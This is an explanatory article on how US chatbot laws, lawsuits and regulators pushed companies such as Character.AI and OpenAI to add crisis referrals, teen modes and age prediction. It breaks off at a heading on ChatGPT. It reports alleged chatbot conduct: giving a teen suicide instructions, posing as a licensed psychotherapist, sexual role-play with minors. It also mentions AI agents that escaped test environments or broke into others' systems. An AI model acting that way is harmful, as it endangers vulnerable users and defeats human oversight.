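# How chatbot developers implemented legal protections for minors and users in crisis, 2024–2026

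## Whom the first chatbot laws protected, and what pushed companies to act

AI chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, help with many tasks, from homework to programming. Companion chatbots can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The best-known companion service is Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters and imitations of celebrities. Teenagers use both kinds. Nearly a third of US teenagers said they used chatbots daily in a Pew Research Center study cited in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026). A Common Sense Media survey, cited in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, found that 72% of teenagers had ever used an AI companion.

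Between 2024 and 2026, bereaved parents sued chatbot companies, state legislatures passed the first laws on companion chatbots, and regulators opened inquiries. Companies introduced stricter modes for teenagers, parental controls, age-prediction software and referrals to crisis hotlines. Character.AI also ended open-ended chat for users under 18. Some of these measures were required by law, but companies adopted others voluntarily, often while a lawsuit was pending. The measures serve two partly overlapping groups, minors and users of any age who express suicidal thoughts.

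In 2026, chatbot laws required companies to protect users who expressed suicidal thoughts, whatever their age. Special rules for minors applied only in some places, and only if the company knew the user was a minor. A 15-year-old who entered an adult's birth date could therefore miss those protections, but would still be covered by the duty to users who expressed suicidal thoughts. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found laws in force in New York, California and Hawaii by September 2026, with nine more states to follow in 2027. New York and California came first, and both passed stricter laws in 2026.

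### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Mondaq, 2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

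The legislature left out three kinds of product:

- bots that serve only for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
- video-game bots that reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, so long as they do not sustain a relationship or tend to draw an emotional response from the user.

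Whether ChatGPT or Claude falls within the definition matters because general-purpose chatbots reach many more people than Character.AI, which had somewhat over 20 million monthly users in October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Lawyers describe the reach of the law differently. The law firm ZwillGen concludes in *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) that it presumably covers most general-purpose models, because a user can prompt nearly any of them to behave like a friend and the law has no test of intended purpose. The summary on Mondaq describes a narrower category of chatbots designed to engage people in ways that can meet social or emotional needs. The wording supports ZwillGen's reading, because legislators wrote "capable of" and excluded productivity tools only if people use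 them for nothing else. Unless a court reads the text more narrowly, the maker of a general-purpose chatbot has good reason to assume that the law applies.

The operator of a covered chatbot, meaning whoever makes the platform available to users in California, has several duties to every user. The operator must give clear notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would mistake it for one. The operator must also disclose, wherever people use the service, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

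A crisis protocol is the procedure a company follows when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and an operator without one may not let its chatbot engage with users. The protocol must prevent the chatbot from producing suicidal or self-harm content. It must also include crisis redirection, a notification that refers users who express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm to a crisis service such as a hotline or text line. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

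From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year, and describe their protocols. They must measure suicidal ideation using "evidence-based methods". ZwillGen takes the phrase to mean that simple keyword filtering is not enough, while the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the legislature did not explain "evidence-based" or "suicidal ideation". An earlier draft would have required third-party audits of operators, but legislators removed that requirement before enactment. In 2026, therefore, the public could read a company's description of its protocol but had no statutory figures on how well it worked. The 2027 reports will only partly fill this gap, because referral counts do not include people in danger whom the system missed.

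Three more duties apply only to a user the operator "knows is a minor". The operator must:

- disclose that the user is interacting with AI, whether or not anyone would be misled;
- show by default, at least every three hours of continuing interaction, a reminder to take a break and a notice that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

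That list does not include parental controls, a teen mode, an age check or any message to a parent. A rival bill, AB 1064, would have gone much further by keeping companion chatbots from minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of conduct such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, quotes his explanation that such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products.

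Under SB 243, a person who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. ZwillGen notes that the fixed minimum makes a claim viable even when the financial loss is small, and that repeated interactions could multiply the damages. SB 243's duties add to those under other laws, so an operator that complies fully can still face a negligence or product-liability suit.

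### New York's Article 47

New York enacted its law earlier, in May 2025, and it took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). The law covers fewer products. *Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2025) describes an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship, romantic or platonic. The system must also meet all three of these conditions: it retains information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction, asks unprompted, emotion-based questions that go beyond a direct response to the user, and sustains an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

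The definition excludes customer-service systems, internal business tools and any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can therefore argue that it sells a work tool and that the tool seldom asks about feelings unprompted. Neither argument is available in California. The strength of these arguments depends on the product. A chatbot with a long memory that regularly asks how the user is coping comes close to meeting all the conditions, however it is advertised.

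New York's central duty resembles California's but is triggered by what the user says. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), nobody may provide an AI companion unless it contains a protocol to take "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" suicidal ideation or self-harm that a user expresses. The protocol must include detecting these expressions and referring the user to crisis services, such as 988, the US suicide and crisis hotline. California mostly implies the duty to detect, but it expressly requires operators to prevent harmful output from the chatbot, and New York has no matching clause.

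New York requires operators to remind all users, whatever their age, that they are not communicating with a human. According to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), the operator must do this at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The article has no separate category for minors, so a 15-year-old who gives a false birth date loses no protection under it.

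New York's attorney general enforces the law and can seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go into a suicide prevention fund. Mitrani notes that the law contains no explicit private right of action, so injured users and bereaved families have no clear way to sue under it.

### A duty that begins with what a user expresses

Both states' laws require operators to refer a user to crisis services when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Neither state defined people in crisis as a class, so the duty covers a 40-year-old with no diagnosis or medical history, and the company needs no information about that person beyond the message. Operators therefore avoid the difficult task of establishing who a user is, and the crisis duty applies much more widely than any rule for minors.

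The duty to refer also doesn't cover someone in serious danger who talks to the chatbot only about work. If someone hints at suicide, perhaps through a story about a fictional character, the duty applies only if the hint counts as an expression of suicidal ideation, a term that both legislatures left undefined. Operators have to analyse conversations closely to catch such hints, and the Future of Privacy Forum warns that this may mean processing and keeping sensitive information about users' mental health, possibly in conflict with privacy law.

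Both laws also require little help. The minimum is a referral, and neither law expressly requires the operator to alert a relative, call emergency services or do anything else if the user reads the hotline number and carries on as before. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon went further. Tobey and colleagues report that these states' laws, all due to take effect in 2027, require escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law will require operators to draw on clinical best practice when deciding how the chatbot should intervene if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources.

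### When a company knows that a user is a minor

California's SB 243 imposes extra duties when a company "knows" that a user is a minor, but it does not define the word. The plainest reading is actual knowledge, meaning that the duties apply only if the company in fact knows the user is a minor. Looser standards exist, and whether the duties cover a 15-year-old who gave an adult birth date depends on which standard applies.

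- Under actual knowledge, the false date normally keeps the teenager outside the rule. The company would need something that corrects it, such as a message from a parent.
- Under a standard of willful disregard, a company gains nothing by looking away. If it has strong evidence that an account belongs to a minor and deliberately ignores it, the law treats the company as though it knew.
- Under "reason to know" or "reason to believe", the test is what a reasonable company would conclude from the information it holds. Months of questions about ninth-grade homework might be enough, even if nobody at the company ever drew the conclusion.

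In most of the twelve states that Tobey and colleagues compare, either actual knowledge or "reason to know" is enough to trigger the rules for minors. Providers in Colorado and Georgia must also estimate users' ages by "commercially reasonable" methods, although Georgia limits this duty according to the risk that users will reach features that can generate sexually explicit content. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains that other legislators avoided the problem of identifying minors by applying some restrictions to all users.

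An actual-knowledge standard encourages companies to learn less about their users, because they then have fewer known minors to protect. California partly addressed this with a separate law, AB 1043, which requires operating systems and app stores to collect users' ages and requires apps to request a signal of the user's age bracket when the user downloads and launches them. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer that receives the signal legally has actual knowledge of the user's age range at every point of access to the application, even if it willfully disregards the signal. In January 2026, Senator Steve Padilla, who had also written SB 243, proposed SB 300, which would have replaced "knows" with "actual knowledge". That is usually the hardest standard to meet, but the committee described the change as an expansion of protection, probably because of AB 1043.

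The accuracy of these signals depends largely on who set up the phone. If a parent entered the true age, the signal identifies the 15-year-old as a minor and overrides the false date in the chatbot account. If the teenager entered the same false date on the phone, the signal repeats it. ZwillGen adds that developers appear to have no duty to request a signal when a chatbot is opened in a browser, and that a developer who has "clear and convincing" internal information about a different age must use that information.

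Conversations are an obvious place to find a user's age. In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), that ChatGPT presented suicide to their son in a harmful way although it was aware that he was 15. The claim has not been tested at trial, but it shows that the word "knows" in SB 243 is ambiguous, because a company may store a chat that mentions a user's age without any employee having read it. Software that predicts age raises a similar doubt. If a model rates an account as probably a minor's, the company surely has reason to believe that the user is under 18, but a probability is not obviously knowledge, and SB 243 does not settle the matter.

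### Four ways to find out a user's age

Age assurance is any method of finding out a user's age or age group. The simplest is declared age, where the service asks for a birth date and accepts the answer. This costs almost nothing and collects little data, but a 15-year-old can get past it in seconds by entering a false date.

Age prediction software uses account data and behaviour the company already has, which may include conversations, to infer whether a user is probably a minor. The user doesn't have to do anything and may not notice. The company no longer has to rely on the age a user gives at sign-up, but the software mistakes some adults for teenagers and some teenagers for adults.

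In facial estimation, the user takes a live selfie and software estimates their age from it, without requiring a document. The estimate's margin of error matters most for people close to 18, who make up much of the group the rules concern. An ID check, which compares the user with a government document, is the most conclusive method but also the most intrusive, and it excludes people who have no suitable document. Both methods count as age verification here because the user has to supply proof. MultiState uses that term only for document checks and classifies approximate methods as age estimation.

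Chatbot companies commonly leave selfie and ID checks to outside vendors such as Persona, an identity-verification company. The vendor collects the image or document, checks it and returns a result. The chatbot company doesn't have to verify identities itself, but users have to trust a second company with sensitive data. Wilkins reports in *Google Settles With Families Who Say It Killed Their Teen Children* that Character.AI built its own tool to identify minors from their conversations but hired another company to check government IDs.

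Statutes do not explain this investment, at least before 2026. *State laws for AI chatbots* (2026), from the AVPA, a trade association of age-verification companies, reported in February that no state yet required users to verify their age before getting general access to AI. SB 243 does not require age checks either. Explaining the companies' motives also requires looking at the courts and regulators.

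### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024. Her son Sewell Setzer III had died by suicide that February at age 14, after months of conversation with chatbots on the service. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had hired both men and signed a licensing deal with the company.

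Garcia's case was about how the product worked. According to Duffy's summary of the complaint, Garcia alleged that the company lacked proper safety measures to keep her son out of an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, that the relationship made him withdraw from his family, and that the platform did not respond adequately when he began expressing thoughts of self-harm. She told Congress in September 2025 that the platform had no mechanism to protect him or to notify an adult when a teenager spent too much time on it. CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide* also reports her testimony that the chatbot engaged in sexual role-play and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist.

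Several of these allegations have a counterpart in SB 243, and the Los Angeles Times credits the lawsuits with prompting California politicians to act. The law's crisis protocol corresponds to the claim about self-harm, its three-hour reminder to the claim about time, and its limits on sexual content to the claim about role-play. It does not require companies to notify an adult. Setzer's age also shows how much the knowledge standard can matter. The service was open to users from 13, so a 14-year-old could have opened an account with his true age, which would have made him a known minor under a law like California's.

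In January 2026, Garcia and the defendants told the court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims", as Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* reported. They still had to finalise the settlement and get the court's approval. If it stands, no jury will decide whether Garcia was right. The defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas at the same time and disclosed no terms. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

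The other leading case concerns a general-purpose chatbot. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. His parents allege that OpenAI designed and distributed a defective product that gave a minor detailed suicide instructions, that it put profit before child safety, and that it failed to warn parents of known dangers.

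OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company's answer to the complaint attributes the harm at least in part to Adam Raine's "misuse" and "unauthorised use", since the terms of service forbid users to seek advice on self-harm. The company also said that he had reported suicidal thoughts from the age of 11, years before he used the product, and that the family had quoted his chats selectively. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the teenager had used ChatGPT in the way its makers programmed it to act. OpenAI's argument from its terms of service, made in late November 2025, is hard to reconcile with New York's Article 47, which was already in force, and California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. Both laws require the operator of a covered chatbot to help a user who raises suicide,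 whatever the terms of service forbid.

The Raine case, which has not reached a verdict, is one of 12 lawsuits that the San Francisco Superior Court is handling together after a hearing on coordination in January 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' motion, which covered the first eight. Five of those involved the death of a user, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three of the five were adults, so protections for minors would not have covered them. In four of the cases the plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a California criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, a claim that does not depend on the user's age.

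Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of eight other states filed separate but coordinated complaints. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, identify the main accusation as deception. The states allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents, while its products were harmful. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to find out whether users were children. Under SB 243, a company owes a user no special duty as a minor if it has not learned the user's age, but the attorneys general treat the failure to find out as part of the wrong.

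### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

In September 2025, before either state law was in force, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to provide information about companion chatbots, including how they test them, make money from them and limit harm to children. The orders required answers but did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. According to ZwillGen, a Senate subcommittee had begun investigating Meta's chatbots and their interactions with minors that August, and 44 state attorneys general had warned twelve AI companies that existing law could make them liable for exposing minors to harmful content.

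The FTC's October 2026 subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI arose from different concerns. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed sending them. According to an unnamed source quoted in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, they seek documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and content about privacy policies. The incidents mostly involved AI agents that escaped test environments or broke into other organisations' systems. The reported subjects do not include protection of minors, although questions about safeguards and marketing could extend to what the companies have promised parents.

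## Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI's main product was open-ended chat with characters that the company or its users had invented. In October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, anyone aged 13 or older could open an account and talk for hours. Over the next thirteen months, the company made the characters tamer for teenagers and let parents see how long their children talked to them. It finally ended open-ended chat for everyone it believed to be under 18, though no US law in force at the time required it to.

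### A separate model for teenagers

Character.AI announced its teen mode on 12 December 2024, three days after two Texas families filed a second lawsuit against the company. They alleged that a chatbot had told a 17-year-old that killing his parents was a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. According to CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*, teenagers and adults would use separate large language models, the software that writes the characters' replies. The company designed the teen model to avoid sensitive and suggestive replies, and put tighter limits on romantic content in particular.

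Character.AI also used classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to find prohibited content in its chatbots' replies. Because users often provoked the worst replies, it began ending conversations when a user's messages broke its rules. When the system detected language about suicide or self-harm, a pop-up sometimes referred the user to a national lifeline. Users of all ages got a notice after an hour on the platform, and minors had less control over it than adults. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reported that the company wanted to "eventually" stop teenagers from dismissing the notice, so they could still dismiss it at launch.

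The teen model protected only teenagers who gave their true age. Character.AI asked for a birth date and blocked people who failed the age gate from trying again. That could stop a 12-year-old from entering an older date afterward, but not a 14-year-old who claimed to be 19 on the first try.

Teenagers who gave their real age could still reach harmful content. Common Sense Media assessed the service in April 2025, four months after the launch, and concluded that it lacked effective guardrails. The assessment, quoted in the Commonwealth of Kentucky's *Complaint* (2026), said teenagers could easily reach explicit sexual role-play, especially in voice mode. Filtering is difficult partly because the characters are meant to produce fiction. Dominic Perella, then the interim chief executive, told Axios that models for entertainment should be "fun to talk to". A filter has to distinguish a frightening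 villain in a harmless story from a character that is harming a teenager.

### Activity reports for parents

Before 2025, parents had no reliable way to learn that a child used Character.AI. The parents in the first two lawsuits all said they had not known. In March 2025 the company introduced Parental Insights, a summary that showed parents how much time a teenager spent on the platform each day, which characters the teenager talked to most, and how much time the teenager spent with each.

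The reports did not let parents read the conversations. A father might learn that his daughter had spent three hours with one character, but not that she had talked about hurting herself. The teenager also had to invite the parent first, so the reports were of little use to families if a child was hiding the app. Parents could not use them to set a time limit or block a character, which may be why Kentucky later alleged that the product lacked parental controls.

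### The announcement of 29 October 2025

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company immediately limited minors to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks. The limit reached zero at the deadline, so teenagers who relied on a character had less than four weeks to stop. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the change affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users.

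The company attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators about the content teenagers might see and how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly". A teen mode is based on the assumption that chat is acceptable for minors once the company has filtered out the worst replies. Character.AI now accepted that long, intimate conversations with a character might be a problem even when its replies were acceptable.

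Harrison Dupré pointed out in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* that the announcement did not mention the lawsuits and cited no internal safety research. She also noted how quickly the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, had changed position. In August 2025 he told Wired that his six-year-old daughter loved the app, and in October he said chatbots were not the way to entertain teenagers. In September, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered the company to answer questions, and more families had sued. Senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors in the week of the announcement. The company's public statements do not show which of these pressures mattered most.

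### Stories replaces chat

Minors kept their accounts. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reported that they could still create images, within safety limits, and reread old chats. The main replacement for conversation was Stories, a form of interactive fiction in which the user selects characters, sets up a scenario, and moves the plot forward by choosing among set options instead of writing messages.

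The set options remove a particular risk of open-ended chat, in which a 15-year-old can tell a character that she wants to die and the model has to generate a reply while playing, say, a jealous boyfriend. Once a story is under way, she cannot write that message or push a scene towards sex or self-harm one message at a time. She is also less likely to form the kind of attachment that Garcia and other parents described, because she directs a plot instead of confiding in a character. For the same reason, Stories arguably falls outside SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot.

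Stories can still contain unsuitable content. Kentucky alleges that it shows minors explicit and romantic relationships and violence. Ending chat prevents harmful replies, but it also makes crises harder to detect. A teenager who cannot write to a character cannot express suicidal thoughts there, so the company has no message to prompt a referral.

### How Character.AI decides who is a minor

A ban needs a better way of finding minors than a birth date typed at sign-up. Character.AI therefore built its own age-prediction model and combined it with checks by Persona, the identity-verification company. Reports by PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, describe the process:

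1. The model estimates whether a user is an adult from login information, activity on the platform and signals from third parties. Harrison Dupré adds that it analyses chats and connected accounts, and EMARKETER that the type of character a user chooses also counted.
2. If the model rates the user as 18 or older, nothing changes and the user need not do anything.
3. If it predicts that the user is under 18, the company moves the account to the under-18 version straight away.
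4. A user who disputes the prediction can take a selfie, from which Persona estimates an age.
5. If the selfie does not settle the matter, Persona asks for a government ID. It deletes the document after a week, and Character.AI says it never sees it.

SB 243 does not settle whether predicting that a user is a minor counts as knowing it. Character.AI restricted accounts based on such predictions anyway, and adults who were misclassified had to prove their age. The restrictions also covered teenagers who had lied about their age and might not have counted as known minors under the law.

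Character.AI began the age check in the United States only. In Fox Business' *Leading AI company to ban kids from chatbots*, the company said it would make similar changes in other countries over the coming months. When the deadline arrived, PiunikaWeb (2025) found that accounts elsewhere still faced no age check, and users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand said they had seen no prompts. The company gave no date for extending the check. The chat ban applied more widely, since eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator, tells parents that under-18s lost open-ended chat from 25 November. Where the age check was not running, the ban presumably depended on the birth date a user had entered, so users could avoid it by entering a false one.

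### Adults flagged and minors missed

Character.AI has published no error rate for the model, so the evidence about its accuracy comes from complaints and from people who tried to get past it. Cubbins, who reports for PiunikaWeb, collected complaints from adults in the week before the deadline. An 18-year-old with a paid subscription had been warned that chat would end, and others who got the warning could not find the page for proving their age. Some of them may not have been flagged at all, because the company seems to have sent the same reminder to many accounts. The complaints do show that the company sent warnings before every adult had a working way to object. Anand said the company was working with Google to use the age checks on Google accounts, partly to reduce such mistakes.

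Kentucky alleges that children could still reach open-ended chat in January 2026 by entering a false birth date. Its complaint cites a 60 Minutes report from 7 December 2025, for which researchers logged in with a fake age after Character.AI had announced the changes. This evidence is limited because a new account has almost no history for a model to analyse. The test shows that a false date still worked at the start, but not that a teenager could go on chatting for weeks unnoticed. Still, some damage can happen before the model has enough data, and a teenager who loses one account can open another.

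### What the company could already tell about users' ages

Character.AI had a good deal of information about users' ages before it built the model. In the first half of 2025, researchers examined what TikTok, Character.AI and the gaming platform Roblox could tell about their users. They wanted to give practical meaning to the "willful disregard" standard in a Colorado privacy amendment that took effect that October. They created accounts, read advertising policies, compared the features open to different ages, and used modified iPhones to intercept the data that the apps exchanged with their servers.

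Character.AI asked for a birth date at sign-up. The researchers found nothing in the apps' traffic that revealed a user's age before the user entered a birth date. Afterwards, fields with the age or birth date appeared repeatedly across separate sessions, which means that the company stored the information and kept using it. The company also gave declared teenagers a different model and offered reports to their parents, which required knowing which users were teenagers. If a teenager gave their real birth date, the company could not plausibly claim under any of the legal standards that it didn't know their age. The researchers did not judge whether any of the three companies had broken the law.

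Teenagers who lied about their age are harder to find. To test whether writing style reveals age, the researchers trained a simple classifier for each platform on messages ChatGPT wrote in the style of teenagers and adults. The Character.AI classifier, built from 673 such messages, classified 76% of the test messages correctly. Artificial messages are a poor substitute for real ones, and the researchers doubted that this accuracy would establish willful disregard.

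The figure still helps show why age prediction flags adults. Suppose a tool is right 76% of the time for both groups and one user in ten is a minor. Among 1,000 users, it would flag 76 of the 100 minors but also 216 of the 900 adults, so nearly three-quarters of the people it flagged would be adults. Character.AI's model can draw on months of conversation instead of a single line and should do much better. But because adults far outnumber minors, even a small error rate would wrongly flag many of them.

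A chatbot does not need to infer a user's age when the user states it. Nolan describes an October 2025 test by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in which an adult reporter told a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that she was a child. Whatever age the company had recorded for the account, the character kept flirting with her after she said this.

### The ban went beyond SB 243

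Newsom signed SB 243 sixteen days before the announcement, and it took effect five weeks after the ban. The law gives known minors three protections beyond those it gives all users, and Character.AI had introduced a similar version of each a year earlier.

| SB 243's duty towards a known minor | What Character.AI announced in December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Disclose that the user is interacting with AI | Disclaimers on every chat that the characters are not real |
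| Give a reminder to take a break at least every three hours | A notice after an hour-long session |
| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct | A separate teen model with tighter limits on romantic content |

Character.AI's existing safeguards may not have fully met the law's requirements. Its notice after an hour would fall short if it did not recur, and Common Sense Media's findings cast doubt on whether the content limits were "reasonable measures". But the company could have complied by fixing those safeguards. The ban is closer to AB 1064, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, and does much of what that bill would have required.

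The ban also gives teenagers more reason to lie about their age. Under the teen mode, a 15-year-old who gave her true age could still chat with characters, though more cautious ones. After November 2025, she could have open-ended chat only by passing as an adult, which gave her the adult model with none of the limits for teenagers. The ban therefore protects more minors than a good teen mode would only if the age model catches enough of those who lie, and Character.AI has not released how many it catches.

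### Arguments over the ban

Some of the company's opponents in court welcomed the ban. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, said in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen another company take responsibility in this way. The argument for the ban is that the families described children who became attached to characters over months, and filtering individual replies does little about attachment. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, instead approved of the ban as an example of a company setting its own limits without a government requirement. She compared it to the age ratings that film and video-game companies adopted voluntarily.

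Garcia called the age check meaningless unless the company explained how it would work. Character.AI later described the steps but gave no accuracy figures, so outsiders cannot judge whether they work. Meetali Jain, another lawyer for the plaintiffs, called the ban a good first step but objected that the company had kept the design that makes people dependent on its characters, to which adults are also susceptible. Better age checks would not address that objection.

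Jain also worried about the teenagers who would lose chat. The company had not addressed how its sudden removal would affect them psychologically, though the plaintiffs themselves said some teenagers depended on it emotionally. The shrinking time limit made the change a little less abrupt, and teenagers could still read their old conversations. But the company cut off the most attached users on the same date as the casual ones, and teenagers who had confided only in the chatbot may have been left with no one to talk to.

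Teenagers could also switch to other companion apps or general-purpose chatbots, some with weaker protections than the teen model that Character.AI had just withdrawn. PiunikaWeb reports that Anand said the company had already lost much of its under-18 audience because of earlier safety measures. If so, restrictions do drive teenagers away, but it is unknown how many moved to another chatbot and how many stopped using them, so it is hard to say whether the ban reduced the risk to teenagers or mostly moved it to other companies.

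Age checks also burden adults. Those the model flags must give an outside company a selfie, and perhaps a passport or driving licence, to keep using a service on which many of them discuss very private matters. Deleting documents after a week limits the exposure, but it does not help adults who would rather give up the service than link their legal name to it.

### State lawsuits after the ban

After Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its two founders on 8 January 2026. *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), by two defence lawyers in Bloomberg Government, described the suit as the first action by a state against an AI chatbot and said other states could copy its approach. Kentucky relies on general consumer-protection and privacy law, so it does not need a chatbot statute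 like California's. The state alleges that the company presented an unsafe product as safe for children, and asks for a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits.

Kentucky argues that the ban is inadequate because minors can get around it with a false birth date and can still use Stories. It also seeks to preempt a defence under Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, by arguing that the company's own model wrote the harmful replies. According to WKMS (2026), Coleman said tens of thousands of Kentuckians use the service, including thousands under 18, and the company said it would keep defending its technology and its commitment to user safety.

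The crisis rules demand little even in a case like that of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado whose death is included in the complaint. She died by suicide in November 2023, a year before the company announced its suicide-prevention pop-up. Kentucky, citing 60 Minutes, alleges that she had mentioned her intention 55 times and that the app never told her parents or sought help for her. SB 243 would now require the company to refer such a user to a crisis service, but not to notify a parent. The 60 Minutes researchers could also click past the suicide help message and continue chatting, which the law does not clearly forbid.

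Fortune (2026) reported that Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro's administration sued Character.AI on 1 May 2026 to stop its chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed doctors. The lawsuit relies on the state's Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone without a licence from claiming to be a medical professional. Under that theory, an adult who asks a chatbot posing as a psychiatrist about depression is as much a victim as a teenager, and the ban on open-ended chat for minors did not protect adults.

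### Bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reported that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The company put its business up for auction, including its users' conversations.

In November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale, or at least to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. According to International Business Times UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*, the sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, linked to profiles and IP addresses, and risk scores that the company had assigned to users it flagged. In some of the chats, people had told "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders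 and suicidal thoughts.

On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the app and the business. The states had found that the buyer was formed only on 13 November, and CNA identified its backer as a venture fund called Octave. The buyer's bid was worth about $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney would pay $20 million for a separate licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* quotes the company's assurance that no accounts of under-18 users, "or their associated data", will go to the buyer. The court set a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sales around the end of the month.

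The exclusion only partly meets the states' demand concerning minors, because it is unclear whom the company counts as a minor. According to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), more than 2.1 million of the US accounts had a declared age under 18. That figure does not include a 15-year-old who entered an adult's birth date. Her chats stay out of the sale only if the company's age model flagged her account and the company also excludes flagged accounts. Someone who wrote their most sensitive messages at 16 and has since turned 18 may not count as a minor either.

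Adults' chats will transfer with their accounts, which the company says is necessary for people to keep their characters and histories. The states object that the contract does not oblige the buyer to honour the existing privacy policy or requests to delete data. The crisis laws protect people of any age who express suicidal thoughts, but the announced terms exclude only minors. Unless the judge adds conditions, an adult's conversation with a character about suicidal thoughts will belong to the new owner.

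## How ChatGPT predicts whether a user is a minor

OpenAI uses age prediction to decide whether a user gets the ordinary version of ChatGPT or a teen mode with stricter content rules. Character.AI used it to enforce a ban, whereas nobody loses access to ChatGPT, so a mistake harms each user less. However, ChatGPT has far more users. OpenAI claimed over a billion a week in September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, so a 1% error rate would affect about ten million people.

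### From the first plan to the current system

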